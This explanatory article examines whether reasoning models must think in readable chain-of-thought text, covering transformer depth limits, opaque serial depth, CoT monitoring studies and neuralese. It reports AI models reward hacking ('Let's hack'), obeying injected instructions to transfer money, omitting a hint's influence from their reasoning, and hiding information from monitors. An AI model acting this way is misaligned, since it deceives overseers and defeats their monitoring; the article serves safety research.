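# Whether reasoning-model training keeps hard thinking dependent on readable written steps

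## How reasoning models think in written text

A reasoning model is a large language model trained to write out its working before it answers a question or takes an action. Researchers call this working the chain of thought (CoT). The model writes it for itself, and can add to it between answers and actions. OpenAI released the first well-known reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that such models now operate computers, work with people and each other, and carry out research projects.

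The chain of thought (CoT) is mostly plain language, so people and other models can read it. Developers now use it as a safety measure by having a second system, the CoT monitor, read it and flag signs of cheating or harm. How long this will work depends a good deal on whether models need the text to solve hard problems or merely happen to write it.

### One token per pass

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Nearly all leading models are transformers, a type of neural network that turns each input token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step brings information to each position from the positions before it, and then a feed-forward step transforms each position's vector separately. After the last layer, the network uses the last position's vector to compute a probability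 for every token in the vocabulary. The system picks one token, adds it to the end of the input, and repeats the process. Each run through the stack is called a forward pass and produces one token.

The number of layers in a network limits how many steps it can compute in a single pass when each step needs the result of the one before. A network with 80 layers has room for about 80 such steps, each no larger than one layer can manage. Wider layers allow more work in parallel, but they do not increase the number of sequential steps.

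Could the network leave a calculation half finished and take it up again in the next pass? Only to a degree. Later positions do have access to the vectors that earlier positions produced, but a position at layer 30 can draw only on what the earlier ones had computed by layer 29. Whatever an earlier position worked out at layer 60 is of use to layers 61 and above. Every path of this sort climbs, and after 80 layers it has reached the top, no matter how many positions it has crossed on the way. The one thing that gets from the top of the stack back to the bottom is the token that the model has just written. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a position paper by some forty researchers from AI companies, academia and safety institutes, conclude that any long enough series of dependent steps must pass through the chain of thought at some point. (The longest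 run of computation that can happen without surfacing as something readable has its own name, opaque serial depth.)

Shuffling cups illustrates the difference between serial and parallel problems. Suppose five cups in a row are rearranged many times, following a written list. To find the final order, one more or less has to apply the rearrangements in turn. Finding whether a coin has been flipped an odd number of times is different, because the order of the flips is irrelevant and many helpers could count separate stretches of the list at the same time. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and fixed numerical precision can compute only functions in the class AC⁰ if it must answer at once. This class contains what shallow circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can compute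 in parallel, and the five-cup problem lies outside it. With T written steps, the same kind of network can compute anything that a Boolean circuit of T gates can compute. For the cups, a number of steps proportional to the length of the list is enough, because the network can write down the current order after each rearrangement and start the next pass from there.

Li and colleagues found that their network is still inside AC⁰ when its chain grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) likewise proves, under somewhat different assumptions, that a logarithmic chain adds little power and that a chain as long as the input adds considerably more.

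Li and colleagues also trained small transformers on four artificial tasks. Modular addition, which can be done in parallel, needed very few layers. The other three tasks were composing permutations (the cups), repeated squaring and evaluating circuits. On these, networks without a chain of thought needed many layers or failed, while networks with one needed only a modest number of layers to succeed.

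These results apply to networks of fixed depth as inputs grow longer, and some depend on conjectures in complexity theory that are widely believed but unproven. They don't establish when a particular commercial model will be unable to solve a particular task in one pass. A deeper network can do more serial steps in a pass, and a better-trained one may need fewer steps to reach the same answer. Some tasks that people find hard also don't require many serial steps. For example, an expert may spend all afternoon trying to recall an obscure theorem that a language model can recall in one pass.

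### From prompts to reinforcement learning

Researchers had models write down intermediate steps before anyone spoke of reasoning models. The survey *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) traces the practice to the "scratchpads" of Nye and colleagues, used mainly to work through computer programs. The name "chain of thought" comes from *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* by Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022). They did no training. They put eight worked examples with written steps before each question, and the model imitated the format. This helped large models on problems that take several steps. On GSM8K, a collection of math word problems, Google's PaLM 540B went from 17.9% correct to 56.9%. The smallest PaLM, with 8 billion parameters, got slightly worse (4.9% to 4.1%), and the largest GPT-3 model also did slightly worse on problems that take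 a single operation.

Wei and colleagues then tried to find out why. In one variant, the model had to print a row of dots instead of words, which gave it extra passes without any content. In another, it wrote its reasoning after the answer. Neither variant did noticeably better than answering directly. Given the architecture, the dots could be expected to fail, since a row of identical dots carries no intermediate result back to the first layer. The model may also have been unable to use the dots because it had not been trained on them. But Kojima and colleagues got much of the benefit from just the instruction "let's think step by step", and two other groups, cited by Li and colleagues, got benefits even when the worked examples contained mistakes.

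Developers then began training models to reason in written text. Pachocki dates OpenAI's first convincing results to a mid-2023 project called RLSlow. OpenAI released o1 in 2024, and the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek followed with DeepSeek-R1 in 2025. The method, reasoning RL, is reinforcement learning that rewards a model for correct final results after it has written a chain of thought. In the simplest form, the model gets a problem whose answer a program can check, and it makes many attempts, each consisting of a chain of thought and an answer. The program marks the answers, and the training procedure adjusts the network's weights to make successful attempts more probable.

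For a problem q, a chain of thought c and an answer a, the reward is R(q, a). This reward doesn't depend on c, so the model isn't directly rewarded for clear, honest or polite reasoning. Training still changes the chain, because it makes the whole successful attempt more likely, including c. Ways of writing that tend to lead to right answers therefore become more common. Korbak and colleagues compare the chain to the network's internal activations, which training also shapes only through their contribution to the result.

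This is why many safety researchers trust a reasoning model's chain of thought more than the text Wei and colleagues elicited by prompting. A prompted explanation comes from a model whose training has rewarded all its output for looking helpful and harmless. If developers don't reward or penalize the reasoning text itself, training gives it no direct incentive to look a particular way. Pachocki writes that OpenAI hid o1-preview's chain of thought from users mainly to protect it from later pressure to make it presentable, and secondarily to keep competitors from training on it. But developers choose whether to leave the text alone, and the training method doesn't enforce that choice. They can also reward shorter chains, a certain style, or valid individual steps, in which case the reward R depends on the chain c.

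### Necessary, legible, monitorable, complete

People often conflate four properties when arguing about the chain of thought. The text is *necessary* if the model cannot do the task without writing out intermediate steps. It is *legible* if a human reader can understand it as ordinary language. *Monitorability* is "the degree to which we can identify particular aspects of a model's actions", such as whether an action will cause harm, a definition that OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) takes from earlier work. The text is *complete* if it records everything that contributed to the result.

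In an example from Wei and colleagues, a model gave the right answer when it wrote out its steps and a wrong one when it didn't. The problem asks how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. When the model had to answer directly, it gave 27. With a chain of thought, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and gave 9.

That model plausibly needed to write the two sums, though one wrong answer is weak evidence and a proper test would repeat the question many times. A stronger model might get 9 in a single pass and then write the same two sums anyway, because it has learned that answers to word problems look like that. Since both models write the same legible steps, reading them can't show whether a model needed them. To find out, experimenters have to remove the text and measure what the model can still do without it, which researchers call its no-CoT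 ability.

Written steps can also be necessary but unreadable. A model might write "blue, blue tray, 9", where "blue" has come to stand for the intermediate result 3. If the model fails when someone deletes "blue", the text is necessary, even though an outsider can't understand it. The limit on layers guarantees only that some information passes through the tokens. The text is in English because models learn from an enormous amount of human writing before reinforcement learning begins. Korbak and colleagues expect models to keep using words roughly as people do unless later training pushes them away from it.

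Whether a chain of thought is monitorable depends on what the monitor is looking for. Suppose "answer: 9" is pencilled in the margin of the question, and the model copies it and then writes out the two sums. A reader could use this text to check the arithmetic but would be misled about whether the model cheated. If the model had written only "the margin says 9, so 9", the chain of thought would reveal the cheating but contain no arithmetic.

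Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran a very similar experiment in April 2025. They added hints to test questions and looked at the cases in which a hint changed the answer. According to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), a Brazilian news report, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases on average and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava argued in July 2026 that a hint can influence the written steps without being mentioned in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the mention test counted as faithful by other measures. The low percentages therefore show that the text leaves out some of the reasoning, but they are a poor guide to how much.

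No written chain of thought can be strictly complete. Even the honest version of the apple text omits how the network got from "23 − 20" to "3" and how it recognised that using apples calls for subtraction, because that work took place inside forward passes. A monitor doesn't need most of these details, and OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that watching the chain of thought for misbehaviour can be far more effective than watching actions and outputs alone. But it does not always help. In a security simulation by the UK AI Security Institute, which Exame also describes, one OpenAI model reviewed the records of another and missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions, but 51% when it also saw the full chain of thought. Evidently, a readable justification can lead a monitor to miss violations it should catch, though the size of the effect calls for some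 caution because OpenAI's published account gives neither the number of records nor an explanation.

Necessity matters more than the other three to the long-run argument because it is the only one that does not depend on the model's habits. Korbak and colleagues distinguish it from a *propensity* to think out loud. A model that writes down its plans out of habit could stop, either through further training or because it has reason to conceal them. If it needs to write in order to form a plan, it can't stop writing and still plan, though it might disguise what it writes.

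### The question and two answers

The question is whether a model's difficult multi-step thinking still has to pass through text after reasoning RL, and whether it will continue to. "Difficult" here refers to how many dependent steps the model needs for a task, which may have little to do with how hard a person finds it. Experiments can answer the first question, though the answer can change with each new model. Answering the second partly means predicting what AI companies will choose to build.

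One view is that transformers must write to do long serial reasoning, that they write in human language by default, and that this will remain so as long as developers keep the architecture and don't train the written reasoning directly. In the talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak (2025) describes this situation as lucky and says it could end. The other view is that the dependence on writing is temporary, because each generation of models does more within a single pass and because new designs can run the same layers several times before each token (recurrent depth) or carry reasoning forward in internal vectors instead of words (neuralese).

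OpenAI's researchers have moved some way towards the second answer. Pachocki wrote in September 2026 that models had become much smarter even without verbalized reasoning. In November, an OpenAI study of the model lifecycle concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they scale. That conclusion rests on two proxies for monitorability, which the researchers call imperfect: how well models perform without a chain of thought and how well they can control what it contains.

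## The case that written reasoning is a safety gift

Korbak recalls in his talk that around 2015, researchers expected capable agents to come from neural networks that reasoned in high-dimensional vectors. People would have had to supervise such agents by their behaviour alone, without seeing their goals, beliefs or plans. The leading agents of 2025 instead came from models that had learned to predict human text and wrote in it before they acted, so a supervisor can read what an agent writes while it is still deciding what to do.

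Korbak and colleagues argue that the most serious harms, such as a sophisticated cyberattack or a model copying its own weights out of a company unnoticed, probably require planning. Planning requires working memory, a place to keep intermediate results and work on them further. On a hard enough task, a transformer has to use its chain of thought as working memory, and "by default, humans can understand this chain of thought". They call this the externalized reasoning property. They add that models tend to write out their reasoning openly even when they don't need to.

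If a model can't plan without writing, and it writes in words people understand, then written reasoning with no sign of a harmful plan is evidence that there wasn't one. This evidence is weak if the model only tends to write down its intentions, since it could have planned without doing so.

### Text as working memory

Li and colleagues proved that a transformer of fixed depth needs written steps to solve inherently serial problems, which is the theoretical basis for the claim that written reasoning is necessary. Their proof also shows what the text does. The gates of any Boolean circuit can be numbered so that each one comes after the gates that feed it. The network writes one token per gate, either 0 or 1. At each step, attention fetches the two input values from the text so far, and a feed-forward layer combines them to produce the next token. That token then becomes input to the first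 layer, so the network can use all its layers again for the next gate.

A very short chain provably adds nothing, because a shallow circuit can try every possible chain in parallel and keep the one whose steps are consistent with each other. This works for ten binary tokens, which allow only 1,024 chains, but not for 1,000 tokens, which allow 2¹⁰⁰⁰. A few written words are therefore poor evidence that a model needed to write.

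Li and colleagues also tested whether written steps help only because they give a network more to learn from. They trained some networks to predict the same intermediate results without letting them read those results back. On the serial tasks, these networks did worse than networks with a chain of thought. On the cup-shuffling problem, accuracy without a chain of thought mostly stayed around 20%, which is what guessing among five positions would give.

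Suppose a network has 100 layers and each layer can do one sequential step. One forward pass then allows about 100 steps. If the network writes 1,000 tokens, starting each pass from the last token, it can do up to about 100,000 steps, but still only about 100 in a row without writing a token. A plan that took 5,000 dependent steps would need at least 50 passes, and its intermediate results would have to go through the written text at least 49 times.

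Each token a model writes can carry only a little information back to the first layer. Google's Gemma 3 models, for example, have a vocabulary of 262,144 tokens, so a single token carries at most 18 bits, whereas the vectors inside the network hold thousands of numbers.

The 100,000 is only an upper bound, though, and a model may use most of its 1,000 tokens on grammar and repetition. The network can also finish thoughts that take fewer than 100 steps without writing anything about them, because they fall within the limit.

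### How much fits between two words

Layers are a loose unit. An attention layer does more in sequence than a plain linear one, and it isn't obvious whether a normalization step should count as a layer of its own. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, replace the layer count with circuit depth, a measure from complexity theory. They break the computation into gates. Each gate either combines two numbers by an operation such as addition or multiplication, or applies a simple function to one number. The depth of a circuit is the number of gates on its longest path from input to output. The depth of a network with weights θ and S parameters is then

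Depth(f_θ) = min over circuits C of (max over paths P in C of length(P)),

where C ranges over the circuits that compute the same function and whose size is at most polynomial in S. Without the limit on size, a gigantic lookup table would make almost any computation look shallow.

Opaque serial depth measures the longest computation that a model can do between one interpretable point and the next. The definition treats the input, the output and, in an ordinary reasoning model, every written token as interpretable. Each point after the input is a function of the interpretable points before it, and opaque serial depth is the largest depth among these functions.

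A tiny network with one input, two hidden layers of four units and one output shows how to count sequential steps. The first hidden layer multiplies and applies an activation function, which takes 2 gates in sequence. The second multiplies, adds four numbers in two rounds of pairs, and applies the activation, which takes 4. The output layer multiplies and adds in the same way, which takes 3. The total of 9 is an upper bound, because a more efficient circuit might compute the same function in fewer steps, and finding the true minimum is generally intractable.

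For the Gemma 3 family, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated upper bounds on serial depth of 4,490 for the model with 1 billion parameters and 11,662 for the one with 27 billion, so the bound grows only 2.6-fold while the parameter count grows 27-fold. Longer inputs also raise the bound very little. For the smallest model it is 4,370 + 8 log₂ T, where T is the length of the text in tokens, so doubling the text adds 8. These results suggest that larger transformers gain much more capacity for parallel work than for hidden serial work, which supports the hope that they will still need written steps for hard thinking. The researchers also conclude that mixture-of-experts models, which run only some of their parts for each token, probably have lower depth than dense ones, but the evidence is thin because they compared a 28-layer mixture with a 48-layer Gemma.

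All of these figures depend on which points count as interpretable, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave that largely to judgement. In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, propose a rule that a company can apply before it trains anything. Under this rule, a point is a readable bottleneck if the model was first trained to produce human-made material there, such as prose, code or images, and can output only tokens that got their meaning in that training. Developers also must not change the model so that the tokens represent another kind of data, such as an encoding of the network's own activations. A blend of several tokens' vectors fails the test because no such blend appears in human text.

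Redwood Research gives a rule of thumb for the depth of a standard transformer under this definition:

depth ≈ layers × (4⌈log₂ width⌉ + ⌈log₂ context length⌉ + 17),

where the width is the length of the network's internal vectors. With 100 layers, a width of 8,192 and a context of 131,072 tokens, this comes to 100 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 8,600. One shouldn't set this number beside Brown-Cohen and colleagues' figures, because Redwood allows more powerful gates. Its formula gives only about 2,000 for the smallest Gemma 3, against their 4,490.

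No open-source model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000 by Redwood's count, and that maximum has grown slowly in recent years. Redwood would be surprised if any closed model had more than twice that depth, but it considers greater depth one possible reason OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessors.

Under Redwood's rule, every token in a model's chain of thought would still count as a readable bottleneck even if reinforcement learning turned the text into private shorthand, because the tokens began as human language. Redwood accepts this so that companies can settle the number in advance, but it means that a low number is not evidence that anyone can understand the text.

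### Why the words should keep their meanings

Optimists expect words in a model's written reasoning to keep their usual meanings because of pretraining, in which the model learns to predict human writing. It can predict what follows the word "refund" only if it treats "refund" roughly as people do. When it later writes out its own reasoning, it draws on the same associations, and it would give the word a new meaning only under some pressure. Researchers call this tendency to keep usual meanings the natural-language prior.

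Brown-Cohen and colleagues say the argument depends on two conditions. Training must have directly pushed the text towards imitating human writing or looking good to human readers, and other pressures on the text must be comparatively weak. The chain of thought of a model that has only learned to follow instructions meets both conditions, while the vectors inside the network fail the first. A reasoning model's chain of thought meets the second less clearly, because reinforcement learning for reasoning also rewards text for being useful to the model. In March 2026 they expected this pressure to be much weaker than that of pretraining, but thought a large increase in reinforcement learning could change that.

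Experimenters can also check whether a model stores information in its exact choice of words. They replace its chain of thought with a paraphrase that means the same to a person and let the model continue from there. If the original wording held extra information, the paraphrase would probably destroy it and performance would fall. Unfamiliar phrasing can also lower performance by itself, so Fabien Roger, who used this test in 2025, first gave the model a little extra training on both versions.

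Even if the prior holds, it makes intermediate results readable but doesn't explain how the model got from one to the next. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a system that writes "The answer is 8" and then "The answer is 7". A reader understands both sentences but doesn't know why the answer changed. Ordinary chains of thought usually explain more than this, because models also imitate the way people set out their reasoning. The prior also isn't guaranteed to hold. Transformers can in theory hide information in text where no monitor would detect it, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect that training aimed at this would eventually succeed.

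### Writing openly without having to

The case also has empirical support. Models that exploited flaws in their reward functions or followed instructions planted by an attacker often wrote in their reasoning that they were doing so. Korbak and colleagues quote phrases such as "Let's hack", and one model wrote that it was transferring money because a website had instructed it to. Written reasoning has also helped researchers notice when a model had memorised a test or recognised that it was being tested. According to Korbak, models often fail to keep something out of their reasoning even when instructed to.

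As Korbak and colleagues point out, it is unclear how many of these catches depended on the model needing to write out its reasoning. Many probably didn't. Special-casing a badly written test takes little planning, so a model that writes "Let's hack" first is most likely doing it out of habit. A penalty for long chains of thought might be enough to teach it to leave that out.

Optimists also appeal to necessity when responding to the experiments in which models used a hint without mentioning it. Korbak thinks researchers have overstated the problem by choosing questions that the models could answer without writing out their reasoning. On such questions, the text need not reflect how the model reached its answer. He cites work from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and from Google DeepMind as evidence that the text becomes more faithful as tasks get harder.

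### From necessary to monitorable

*When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper by Scott Emmons, Erik Jenner and colleagues, distinguishes text that carries out a computation from text that rationalizes an answer the model has already reached internally. A model can leave its real reason out of a rationalization without making the answer worse, but when the text does the computing, the model fails the task unless it writes out the steps.

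Their experiment used tasks that a model could do well only with a chain of thought. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the experimenters then looked for prompts that would let the model succeed while a monitor missed what it was looking for. The models struggled to succeed and evade the monitor at the same time. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, a later paper by Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), reports that the monitors' results were perfect or close to it. This is stronger evidence than a model's ordinary behaviour could give, because the experimenters were trying to make the monitor fail. However, it covers only models from 2025 and the prompts the experimenters thought of.

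A second Google DeepMind study, *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025), tested five models without asking them to hide anything. Gemini 2.5 Pro graded their reasoning on hard science, mathematics and puzzle benchmarks. The study kept only correct answers, on the grounds that a model must have done the necessary reasoning somewhere to reach them. Average legibility scores ranged from 97.3% for Qwen3 235B to 99.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Coverage scores, which measure whether the text contains all the reasoning a user would need to reach the same answer, ranged from 95.3% to 99.4%.

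Those scores are high, but they don't quite establish the point the argument depends on. The researchers chose hard tasks and assumed the text was necessary, but didn't test this by removing it. And even if a reader could reach the answer from the text, it may still leave out something that moved the model towards that answer.

Bürger and colleagues went looking for such omissions in October 2026. Suppose a model diagnoses a patient from a list of facts, one of which is the patient's sex. The researchers generate many answers with that fact in the prompt and many without it. Call the share of correct diagnoses p₁₁ with the fact and p₀₁ without it. Then

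R = (p₁₁ − p₀₁) / p₁₁

is a lower bound on the share of correct answers that the fact systematically influenced. A language model acting as judge reads the chains behind the correct answers and finds the share, π, in which the model actually used the fact in its reasoning; merely repeating it doesn't count. The monitorability score is M = min(1, π/R). If the model is right 50% of the time with the fact and 40% without it, R is 0.2. If only 2% of the chains use the fact, M is 0.1.

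To restrict the score to necessary text, the researchers counted only cases in which the model gave the correct diagnosis less than 1% of the time when it had to answer immediately. In those cases it can't have had the answer ready and then written a justification for it. They also required the fact to raise accuracy by more than 8 percentage points, so that a model didn't have to mention every trivial influence. They drew separate batches of 1,000 chains for choosing the cases and for scoring them, because using one batch for both would have lowered the scores.

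On a thyroid-diagnosis task with ten possible conditions, Qwen3-8B's scores were close to zero for two facts, the patient's sex and an entry labelled "query on thyroxine". Sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers and the thyroxine entry at least 24%, but the chains almost never used either in their reasoning. Sex and age also scored well below 1 on a second medical task with 48 possible diseases. Two other facts, one of them in a task about guessing an Olympic athlete's sport, scored below 1, but the differences weren't statistically significant.

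The experiment also weakens the usual excuse for the hint studies, which is that the chain of thought only rationalizes an answer the model had already reached. The researchers found cases this can't explain, in which two small models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma-4-E4B, gave the hinted answer only after writing a chain of thought, and the chain still left out the hint's influence.

A defender of the original argument could reply that the model needed the text to reach a diagnosis but not to account for the patient's sex. It might work through the laboratory values in writing, then adjust for sex in the last forward pass. To test this, Bürger and colleagues took chains the model had written without the fact in the prompt and found the earliest point where its answer had settled. They then added the fact to the prompt, kept the internal vectors of the written text frozen, and read off the answer. If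 the model adjusted at the end, the answer should have shifted about as much as in the main experiment. It shifted only about 7% as much for sex and 14% as much for the thyroxine entry.

Most of the influence thus seems to have entered while the model was writing, without the model writing about it. The test isn't conclusive, because the researchers checked only twenty points in each chain, and the text may already have been leaning towards an answer at the point they used. The model may have applied a different normal range for women without saying so, the fact may have slightly influenced many small steps, or the model may have considered the fact explicitly in its internal vectors. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these possibilities.

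A model may need to write a text without that text revealing what a monitor is looking for. Bürger and colleagues therefore propose asking how far the specific thing being monitored depends on the text. The writing may be necessary only for the answer, or also for the influence in question, as it appears to have been for the patient's sex. In the most demanding case, the model needs some number m of consecutive forward passes devoted mainly to the thing being monitored. They think that Emmons, Jenner and colleagues very probably tested this last case, which would explain why those researchers' monitors did so well, and they hypothesise that text becomes monitorable once m is large enough. Nobody has yet measured how large m must be. Even then, a model could in principle write unrelated words while it works, so the hypothesis assumes that the model has little control over its text and that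 training hasn't distorted it.

This distinction matters for safety because a monitor is more likely to catch a complex plan than a slight bias. A model might need many forward passes to work out an elaborate way to cheat on a programming task, which would give a monitor a good chance of seeing the scheme, but it needs hardly any to hard-code the expected test results. If a model detects that it is in training and its judgement of a borderline request shifts slightly as a result, that would resemble the thyroid case. Korbak and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that even when a model has to write out its reasoning, the written steps could all look harmless, and they left open whether the worst harms require difficult reasoning.

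The new result also has limits. The largest model had 31 billion parameters, the tasks were benign, and a fact that accounts for a fifth of the correct answers is closer to a mild influence than to scheming. The method can't show whether any single chain was influenced, and a model that cited every fact indiscriminately would get a perfect score. The result therefore doesn't refute the claim about long plans, which remains plausible and has support from the experiment by Emmons, Jenner and colleagues.

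That claim depends on the network's depth as well as the plan. A plan with 300 steps, each depending on the last, takes at least three passes through a 100-layer network, with text written between passes. If the network ran the same layers three times before each token, it could complete the plan without writing any text along the way.

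## The case that the dependence on text is temporary

In his talk, Korbak listed four threats to readable reasoning: running the same layers several times, language that drifts away from legible English, training the chain of thought directly, and training aimed at something else that distorts it indirectly. Nine months later, Pachocki named a cause not on that list, saying that better pretraining was making models much smarter "even without using verbalized reasoning at all".

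People who expect the dependence on text to end disagree about why it will. Some think developers are eroding it through their choices of architecture and training, in which case a company can keep its models readable by rejecting certain designs. Others think rising intelligence erodes it under any architecture. If so, a company would also have to limit how intelligent its models become, or find another way to supervise them.

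### Erosion by choice

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, describes a fictional company whose AI researchers get neuralese to work. The company's model sends the vector at the top of its network back to the early layers, so it can continue a thought without first putting it into a word. Kokotajlo and his co-authors compare today's models to a person with short-term memory loss who has to keep writing notes.

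They didn't think the switch was inevitable. As far as they knew, no leading company had put neuralese into its best models, and they guessed that the gain was still too small to justify the less efficient training. They expected better techniques to change this. They also described other routes to a similar result, such as training models to think in an efficient artificial language, or training English chains of thought to look nice until models learn to pass each other messages that seem harmless. They acknowledged that the first AIs to automate AI research might still think in mostly faithful English, which would make their story considerably more optimistic.

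The essay *On Thinkish, Neuralese, and the End of Readable Reasoning* explains why the text might become harder to read even in an ordinary transformer. Human languages shorten words and change their meanings slowly, because listeners have to understand speakers. A chain of thought can change faster because it only has to help the model reach the right answer, whether or not a person can follow it. But the essay also reports that OpenAI's o3 drifted furthest from normal English and that the company's later models, up to GPT-5.2, became more legible, apparently because OpenAI corrected the problem. If so, developers have some control over the drift.

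Developers can also do damage by accident. OpenAI discovered that it had graded chains of thought during reinforcement learning, against its own policy. In *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, Redwood Research judged that OpenAI's follow-up investigation removed about 80% of the concern the mistake would otherwise have raised.

The signatories of the 2025 position paper by Korbak and colleagues include Kokotajlo, Pachocki, and Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris, who help lead Redwood. By September 2026 some of them were arguing with each other. According to Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, Greenblatt and other safety researchers said that OpenAI's new flagship, GPT-6 Astra, did less of its reasoning in visible text, the kind of change the position paper had asked developers to report. Pachocki answered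 that Astra's depth of computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's, according to Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem*.

A factor of two matters, but it doesn't end the dependence on text. A model with 200 layers instead of 100 would still have to write something at least once during a plan of 300 dependent steps. Critics worry more that companies will go further, since a company that benefits from a little looping has a reason to try more. In October 2026, Korbak and two colleagues, whom OpenAI had dismissed for reasons that the two sides dispute, asked frontier companies to stop making changes that further reduce monitorability for as long as they rely on it for safety. This request is useful only if companies can still preserve monitorability.

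### Erosion by intelligence

In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki describes chain-of-thought monitoring as a way to watch the capability a model gains from reasoning in text. Monitoring was never meant to reveal bad tendencies that a model can act on without that text. How capable a model is without text therefore matters, not just what share of its total ability that represents.

Suppose a model can do two-minute tasks without writing anything and ten-hour tasks with a chain of thought, measured by how long a skilled person would take. Its successor can do twenty-minute tasks without writing and hundred-hour tasks with a chain of thought. Both figures have risen tenfold, so text is as important for the successor's hardest work as it was before. But the successor can do tasks of between two and twenty minutes without leaving a written record. Whether this is dangerous depends on which harmful plans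 a skilled person could work out in twenty minutes.

A network can learn to do more in one pass without getting any deeper. Someone who works out 17 × 24 on paper writes 17 × 20 = 340, then 17 × 4 = 68, then 340 + 68 = 408. This takes three lines but only two steps that must happen in order, because neither product depends on the other. A network can compute both products at once and then add them, and one that has memorised the answer can skip the arithmetic. Better pretraining can give a network more such shortcuts, so a long chain of thought doesn't prove that the problem required one.

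The argument from intelligence has limits. Li and colleagues proved that a network of fixed depth and precision cannot track an arbitrarily long series of cup rearrangements in one pass, however well it is trained. Text would therefore remain necessary for some problems. The argument is strongest as a claim that these problems would include fewer and fewer of the tasks people worry about.

In his essay, Pachocki gives two other reasons why monitoring is getting weaker, and only the first fits the argument from intelligence. The first is that models have become better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it. The second comes from how companies use the models, which now mix their reasoning with tool use and with messages to people and other AIs. OpenAI has to supervise many of those messages, which blurs the line between text that it trains and text that it leaves alone.

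The later lifecycle study by OpenAI also supports both views. Ability without a chain of thought rose as the base model got better at predicting text (lower perplexity), but some architectural changes raised it too. Outsiders will find it hard to tell how much each contributed to this ability in a particular commercial model, and OpenAI has an interest in attributing it to better prediction rather than to its own design choices.

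Pachocki calls the problems "not necessarily insurmountable". He hopes to learn how different training objectives and forms of computation interact, and to train monitors that read the network's internal activations along with its text. He also thinks no company can responsibly keep scaling at full speed for much longer. So developers still have a choice even under the argument from intelligence, though they would give up far more by forgoing smarter models than by forgoing looped layers.

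### How much a token leaves out

The bandwidth argument is the best-known reason to expect neuralese. If a vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, choosing one of them conveys at most log₂ 100,000 ≈ 16.6 bits. The vector that the network computes before it chooses is far larger. With 8,192 numbers of 16 bits each, it has room for

8,192 × 16 = 131,072 bits,

or about 7,900 times as much as the token. *AI 2027* puts the potential gain from passing the vector back at over 1,000 times more information.

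These figures measure capacity, so they put an upper limit on what the model can lose when it picks a token, but they don't show how much of that was useful. Someone halfway through 8,734 × 6,892 needs to remember that 8,734 × 2 = 17,468 and which digit comes next. That is a few dozen bits at most, which a few tokens can hold. The rest of the vector may contain duplicates, rounding noise, or details that only mattered for choosing the current word.

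The network also keeps much of the information that the token omits, because later positions can still access the earlier vectors through attention. Only information that has to return to the lower layers must pass through the token. A model can send more of it by writing more tokens, since 100 tokens carry up to 1,660 bits.

Turning a thought into a word even has an advantage, because a written "3" is still exactly 3 after ten thousand steps, while a small error in a vector can grow each time the network processes it. But 16.6 bits overstates what a word usually conveys, because ordinary sentences are predictable. A word that the model had a 50% chance of writing conveys one bit. To measure how much the bottleneck limits a model, researchers have to train models with and without it and compare their results.

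### What makes neuralese hard to train

A model that can use both vectors and words can in principle do anything that a model limited to words can do, but training may not teach it to.

Human text gives word-based reasoning a head start. The internet is full of proofs, arguments and worked solutions in which people wrote out their steps, and there is no similar collection of useful thoughts stored as vectors. A model also has to produce essays, emails and code, so it would have to translate any internal concepts that were far from human language. Developers can avoid part of this problem by pretraining an ordinary transformer and converting it afterwards, but the conversion takes extra work.

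Losing parallel training is probably the bigger obstacle. During pretraining, the whole text is known in advance. In *AI 2027*'s example sentence, "This is an example", a transformer can practise predicting "is", "an" and "example" at the same time because it already has the correct words before each of them. If each position also needs the previous position's final vector, the network has to process the positions one by one. For a text of 4,096 tokens and a network of 100 layers, the longest sequence of layer computations that must run one after another grows from 100 to 409,600. The amount of arithmetic is about the same, but most of the hardware sits idle.

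Long chains of vectors are also unstable to train, because the error signal has to travel back through every step. If each step shrinks the signal by 1%, only about 0.004% is left after 1,000 steps, and if each step enlarges it by 1%, it grows about 21,000-fold. Researchers can instead send the signal back through only the last few steps, but then the model isn't directly trained on the earlier ones.

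These drawbacks matter less in reinforcement learning, where the model has to generate its attempts one token at a time anyway. Kokotajlo and his co-authors therefore expected neuralese to become more attractive as companies did a larger share of their training after pretraining. The drawbacks also apply mainly to designs that pass a vector from one token to the next. A network that loops through its layers a fixed number of times before each token can still train on all positions in parallel, so companies would probably adopt looping well before full neuralese.

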